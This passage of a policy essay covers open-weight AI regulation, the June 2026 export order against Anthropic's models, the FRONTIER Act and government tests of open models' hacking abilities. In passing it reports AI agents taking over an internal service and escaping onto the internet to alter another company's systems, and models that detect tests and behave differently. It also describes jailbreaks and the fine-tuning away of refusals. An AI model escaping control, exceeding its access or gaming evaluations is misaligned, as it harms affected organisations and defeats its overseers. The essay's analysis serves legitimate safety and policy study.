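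A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the attack, since both of OpenAI's models were closed, but it might have made the investigation harder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the attack and identify the stolen credentials. The company first tried leading models through commercial APIs. Its requests contained real attack commands, and the models' filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) appears to identify these models as Anthropic's.

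Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would usually take, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an attack.

A filter that screens requests only by their content can block legitimate defenders when they most need access. Defenders could use open-weight models instead, or providers could verify them in advance and give them a less restricted hosted model. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme, but only after the attack. Earlier registration would not have solved the confidentiality problem, because investigators would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside provider.

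One investigation cannot show whether open models generally help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion when the filters blocked its requests, so the refusals hindered its analysis but not the detection. It also had the machines and specialists to run a large model at short notice, which a small hospital may not have. It did not compare GLM-5.2 with a closed model whose filters had been relaxed for verified defenders. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

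## Federal power over closed models: the June 2026 order and the bills in Congress

OpenAI could lock away its research model in July 2026 because it held every copy. Anthropic also held every copy of its models, so a US Commerce Department order was able to take two of them offline worldwide in June, although Congress had never expressly given the department power to recall an AI model. Bills in Congress would create that power and limit it.

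### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group.

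Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

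The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes what each side said afterwards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

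Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

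Commerce made no test results public at the time, so outsiders could not tell which side was right about the danger. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic House members wrote to Lutnick to ask for the evidence. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

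The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, mostly to defend critical infrastructure, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The model with fewer safeguards returned first because the government could approve its users. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes what the company offered in return for, or at least alongside, better relations: more testing with the government before release, more information sharing, and a common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

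### Whether access is an export

Commerce used export control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company privately and immediately by sending an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

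Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Because the order also shut out users in Canada, that regulation is a poor basis for it.

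Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch, because a user who prompts a model never sees its weights, architecture or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce itself said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

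Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which particular answers, such as working attack code, count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were unreliable, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

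Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Commerce's reading of the law would allow it to send a similar letter to any American company that hosts a powerful model.

### Why the order could not have recalled published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by the time the letter arrived, and Anthropic could not have switched them off. A licence requirement for future exports would then have had little effect.

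The legal basis would also have been weaker. Export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption even for a hosted model. A file that anyone may download fits the exemption much better. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on model weights did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded those controls in May 2025.

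Commerce would have a better argument for stopping an American company from uploading the weights of an unpublished model than it had for cutting off Fable's users. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself.

Foreign developers used the shutdown to advertise open weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days, promising access without borders, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one of Alibaba's, according to Lawfare. A month later, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something held in one place, and that similar abilities were already spreading. Its best evidence, though, concerns closed models. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in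 two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, did so in three. The article concedes that the new open models had not been shown to match Mythos, and that an export control can buy time.

### Voluntary testing and its exclusion of open weights

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed a much gentler measure, Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* describes the order as mainly about how to measure the models' capabilities, who gets early access to them, and how developers coordinate releases with the government.

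The June letter made it harder for a developer to decline. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer launched its new models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, the government had requested the limited launch. The developer called it a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process.

Little is public about the testing programme that followed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls. MacCarthy reports that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, both the Chinese ones that many American businesses use and American ones such as Meta's. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry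 group. They were responding to officials who had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt them from testing. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. He argues that it would be odd if publishing the weights excused Meta from the tests.

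Testers can measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone, and for an open-weight model this is more useful than testing its safeguards. The usual objection, that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can strip them out in minutes, doesn't apply to this kind of test. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, by fine-tuning or distilling the models. This is not very convincing, because a company that hosts a model can refuse a fine-tuning request or suspend the customer.

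MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail. Critics say a ban would stop law-abiding American companies while attackers downloaded the weights abroad. He answers that most people get models from a repository such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and American law can reach both. His answer is reasonable for the largest models, which need more computing power than most people own, but weaker for smaller models and for users who can rent machines in another country. MacCarthy accepts that those cases call for international cooperation, particularly with China. He thinks the United States would have more bargaining power if every model, open or closed, had to pass its tests before entering the American market.

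### The FRONTIER Act

Two of the four House members who questioned the June order have their own bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would replace voluntary testing with legal duties and give the Commerce Department an express power to stop a model.

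The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, combines a model-based trigger with an entity-based one. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its further duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
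|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties | Report on each new model; report safety incidents | Also a public safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and summaries of the risks of internal use | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

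These tiers would cover a laboratory that spends heavily and gives its models away. The bill sets a much lower revenue threshold than the state laws and adds a spending threshold, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended.

The bill also goes further than the state laws on what a framework must contain. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements, so a developer could not satisfy the law by following a weak plan of its own. The yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, while the licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no method for comparing the two. It also shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct.

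Two definitions matter for the gaps in the state laws. Catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, so it can cover an attack that people direct closely. A developer must also report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. This requirement would probably have applied when OpenAI's agents took over an internal service in June.

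The bill counts publishing weights as deployment, so the developer must post a report on the model by the time it uploads the files. Releasing the weights of a model previously available only as a hosted service can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new report. The company could not rely on its assessment of the hosted version. It also could not dismiss a danger because other models give out the same information, since the bill disregards publicly accessible information only if the source is not itself a foundation model. This is a stricter version of marginal risk than most open-source advocates would accept, because it ignores much of what users can already get from existing open models.

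### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, so it could have applied to the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Secretary could also limit an order to one channel of access, for example by allowing a company to keep selling a hosted model while forbidding it to publish the weights.

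The process has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. The developer can then ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A final order requires a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Every order must state what would end it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

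This is much better than a private letter that gave no detailed reasons. But under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A shutdown as long as the one in June, which lasted 18 days, could begin and end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it.

Orders would reach modified and distilled models, but not everyone who holds one. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order against a model would also cover any version made by changing its weights and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This prevents a developer from evading the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that hosts the model under contract would therefore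 probably have to stop hosting it. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, even though the order covers that copy.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An action that ignored the procedure would be unenforceable. This might not have stopped the June letter, because Commerce justified it by the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could try to do the same, and a court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

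### Preemption and the November revision

The Constitution lets Congress override, or preempt, state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, so Colorado's and Texas's rules on deployers would remain in force. States could also protect minors and apply general laws, such as those on fraud.

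A single national law would spare developers from filing similar reports under several sets of rules. But the preemption clause covers more developers than the federal duties do. It protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model of any size, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. If California concluded that a smaller model, or a heavily modified public one, could help to cause a catastrophe, it could not require the company behind that model to disclose its risk assessments, and federal law would not require it either.

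The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange an audit. CQ Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp noted that an earlier draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have limited preemption to three years. The July bill has no such limit.

Trahan was reworking the bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports, while states could require stronger audits. The revision would also widen incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI while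 people do little of the work, and submit it to audits.

Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes Trahan's version more likely to advance, but a Republican president can still veto it.

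### The Kill Switch and superintelligence bills

Ted Lieu, a Democrat who also signed the June letter to Lutnick, has proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act earlier, when a catastrophe is impending.

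A kill switch works for hosted systems. If the bill also required one for downloaded copies, no publisher of weights could comply, and the bill would in effect ban open release. SB 1047 avoided this by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would forbid the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the abilities to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the definition might cover existing models, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into secured systems.

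A pause would come early enough to prevent the release of dangerous weights, which a kill switch cannot do. But it would also stop work on models that might have proved harmless or useful, and it would not stop a laboratory in China from publishing its own weights. Supporters would have to show that the danger is great enough to justify these drawbacks, or that other countries would agree to pause too.

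Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act deals more directly with those who modify a model after its release. It would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, which might include tools for removing a public model's refusals. The ban would be easier to enforce against a company that sells such a tool than against someone who shares it anonymously.

### One firm under the three bills

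Suppose a firm has earned $300 million and spent $2 billion on AI development over the past three years. It now publishes the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the model is at twice the threshold, and the firm is a large frontier developer. It falls far short of the very large tier, which requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. If the firm's figures were yearly, its three-year totals would be $900 million in revenue and $6 billion in spending, and it would still be in the middle tier.

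Once the bill's duties took effect, the firm would have to register with the Commerce Department before developing or releasing the model. It would need a public framework that met the federal minimum. By the time it uploaded the weights, it would also have to publish a report on the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. No official would have to approve the release, and no licensed verifier would examine the firm's precautions. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the firm was following its framework. The firm would also send the government summaries of the risks of its internal use, normally every three months, and report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Each violation could cost the firm up to $1 million a day.

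For developers like this one, the federal bill is stricter than the three state laws it would replace. The firm's yearly revenue is below $500 million, so the state laws would require little more than a basic report on the model and notice of serious incidents.

If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk the day before a firm published a model's weights, the Secretary could issue an emergency order to keep them private. If the finding came a week later, the Secretary could order the firm to close its own service and delete its uploads, but other people's copies would keep working. A start-up that had fine-tuned one of those copies for a few thousand dollars would not be a frontier developer, so the Secretary could not issue an order against it in its own right.

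If the AI Kill Switch Act covered the firm and the firm also hosted the model, it would need a way to shut that service down. It would have nothing to shut down if it only published the weights and the Act's shutdown duty applied only to hosted systems.

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the firm's position would depend mainly on what its model can do. The firm could not release a model that met the bill's definition, either openly or through an API. The ban on release would not cover a less capable model, but the pause could still prevent the firm from training a successor.

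## What tests of open-weight models show

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would require a finding about how dangerous a model is. For an open-weight model, regulators also need to know how much danger publishing the weights adds, because blocking a release takes a cheap and private tool away from people who would not misuse it. Researchers have tried to measure that added danger since 2024. Most of their evidence concerns cyberattacks, and a smaller amount concerns biological weapons.

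### Measuring marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating marginal risk. The analyst names a specific threat, assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it, and then estimates how much risk a release adds. According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the analyst must also judge how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

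Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before the finished update reaches users. In a finding from October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI collects its findings. A criminal could use such an attack before users update. But a skilled person can also work out the flaw from a published fix, so estimating the marginal risk requires knowing what such people charge, how long they take, how many criminals cannot hire one, and whether a hosted model would do the same job or refuse. Defending against such attacks may be fairly easy, since the software maker can shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

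When Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to earlier research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. They also found that researchers often disagreed because their studies covered different steps of the problem. For example, a study showing that a model gives dangerous instructions does not contradict one showing that a search engine gives them too.

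The US government adopted a similar approach that summer. An executive order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open-weight models. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency weighed the risks of open weights rather than those of AI in general. It concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights, as Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains. NTIA recommended monitoring instead. Officials would measure how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones, and could still restrict access later if the evidence justified it. The Benton Institute reproduces these recommendations.

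Governments now measure that lag. The models have also become much better at hacking. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, no model could successfully attack a simulated network without hints. In July 2026, an open-weight model completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated network.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this describes only the released version, which an attacker can change. The OpenAI team therefore acted as an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They produced one version that no longer refused requests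 and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

The safeguards did not hold. The altered model refused almost none of the unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

In biology, the team tested whether the model could answer questions about creating a biological threat, supply practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test, experts wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, and 12 biologists with doctorates provided the human baseline. Training improved many of the scores, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The best version beat the experts on long written answers but not at finding mistakes in procedures.

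The team then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, the only competing open model in that comparison.

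The hacking results were weaker. After practising on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, gpt-oss improved on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error and remained behind o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security knowledge, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

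OpenAI took these results as support for publishing the model, since it would add at most a little to what people could already do with other open models. The company was judging its own product, but retraining only gpt-oss, not the competing open models, made the test stricter because it probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

Using o3 as a standard is harder to defend, because two models with equal scores can pose different risks. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. OpenAI can suspend a customer who does that, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, so a determined attacker might have got better results from the model.

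The hacking result was likely to become outdated quickly. If gpt-oss failed because it was poor at long tasks in general, any developer who fixed that weakness for ordinary customers would also make their model better at hacking.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered ones in unrelated subjects.

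This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive modification, but the models had less than a hundredth as many weights as GLM-5.3. Users can also give a filtered model the information it is missing, which is the usual weakness of filtering. That weakness is serious here because Wallace and colleagues found that web browsing was one of the main reasons their retrained model improved in biology.

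OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering training data. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two studies are compatible, since a model can learn a great deal from half of a large dataset. Together they suggest that a light filter achieves little and a developer has to remove nearly all of the relevant material. Removing that much may be practical for biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised, but it looks much less practical for hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skills that customers want.

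Developers of the leading open models have not demonstrated a durable safeguard of either kind. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but this did not stop the tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found GLM-5.2 harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open models. But it still helped develop attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. CAISI adds that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well the model resists such prompts.

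### The joint test of Kimi K3

The most informative government test so far took place just before an open-weight release. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

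One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches between triggering the flaw and taking control of the program. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the model runs code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

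The other part was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

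Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. The scores therefore don't reflect that an ordinary customer could get Kimi K3's full hacking ability but not that of the American models.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the single completed run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it initial access. Real companies may be harder targets, because the simulated network had no staff or software looking for intruders and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The institutes also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

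Such tests help people outside government only if governments publish them. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

### How far open models trail

Testers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model and counting the months between their release dates. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. The lag averaged three months in a study published in October 2025. For models released since January 2026, it averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

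AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, as of July 2026, the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February on these tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few of these networks. It also did little to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

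Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch AI index of hacking ability and finds a somewhat longer lag. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics and put it about eight months behind the frontier overall, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

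| Measure | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | July 2026 | Separate hacking skills | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
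| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | Long attacks without human help | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | October 2026 | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation in the estimated lag comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on AISI's short tasks but eight months behind on CAISI's mix of tests. The dependence on test choice also makes it hard to say whether open models are catching up. AISI thinks they are, at least in hacking, because the lag it measured for most of 2025 was longer, at 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's general index suggests they are falling slightly further behind.

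In November 2026, the testing company Vals compared a downloadable DeepSeek model with a model that OpenAI offers only to approved customers, and found only a small gap. In two simulated break-ins, the OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of its objectives and the DeepSeek model 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report that relays WIRED. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to use one company's network to break into another's. There the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. A criminal who can tolerate several failed attempts may care more about price than score.

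### Estimating when an open model will catch up

If a closed model first passes a hacking test in April 2026 and open models lag by 4 to 7 months, an open model should pass it between August and November 2026.

Actual results allow a rough check of the estimate. No model had completed "The Last Ones" until Anthropic's Mythos Preview did in April. Kimi K3 completed it in July, about a month earlier than estimated, but only once in ten attempts, compared with three successes for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 had not passed if passing requires succeeding as often as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's hacking index also suggests a slower pace. GLM-5.3 came out in August with a lag of 6 to 7 months, which puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before the large improvement in April.

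The estimate therefore depends on several assumptions. The new test has to resemble the tests used to measure the lag, and both models need the same passing standard and computing budget. The lag should be counted from the closed model's release, even if testers publish its result months later. The lag also has to stay about the same after an unusually large jump in capability, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open models will match the jump in April.

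Developers must also keep publishing their best models, and it has become less certain that they will. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release. If other developers do the same, open models could fall further behind in hacking while keeping up in everything else. But the lag would shrink again if just one capable laboratory published an unrestricted model.

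AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. There is some evidence that defenders use this time. Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, and they later disclosed about 120 per cent more security flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms, according to a research summary reproduced by Mediafax. The difference was only about 40 per cent when the comparison group was large firms outside China, and Anthropic chose the 13 firms itself, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Small organisations without early access may gain little time.

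The attacks they need to prepare for are also getting harder to stop. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models had taken over the research section of a simulated company network with much stronger protections and no planned route for an attacker. The slower one needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, an open model with the same ability would be much more dangerous than Kimi K3, and on AISI's figures one could arrive during 2027.

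### Small additions that add up

Measuring marginal risk avoids blaming open models for dangers that already exist. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals find the model useful. To prove that its publication caused additional harm, an investigator would have to show that without it the hackers would have failed, attacked fewer targets or spent more. Without that comparison, a regulator could withdraw a useful model and leave criminals almost as well equipped as before.

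But the method has a weakness when developers release one model after another, because each published model raises the baseline for judging the next. The retrained gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI considered a small addition. If ten developers each published a model 4 points better than the last, every release would look equally harmless, but the tenth would be 40 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

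Hacking ability is already rising this way. On "The Last Ones", the best open model reached step 11 in June and step 17 in July. Two more gains of that size would take it to step 29, just past the leading American models' July average of 28.5.

The choice of comparison can hide or reveal such a rise. Tse and colleagues recommend the most thorough testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. That saves effort on weak models, but the best closed models keep improving, so open models that stayed six months behind them could become very dangerous without ever qualifying for that testing. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by leaving other AI models out of the comparison. A regulator could also compare each new model with the tools available in a fixed year, so that earlier releases do not raise the baseline.

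Judging a model only at release has a further problem. Tse and colleagues point out that people may fine-tune the model afterwards, and that some models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A developer would have to repeat the assessment when better tools or methods appear, but by then it could no longer withdraw the weights.

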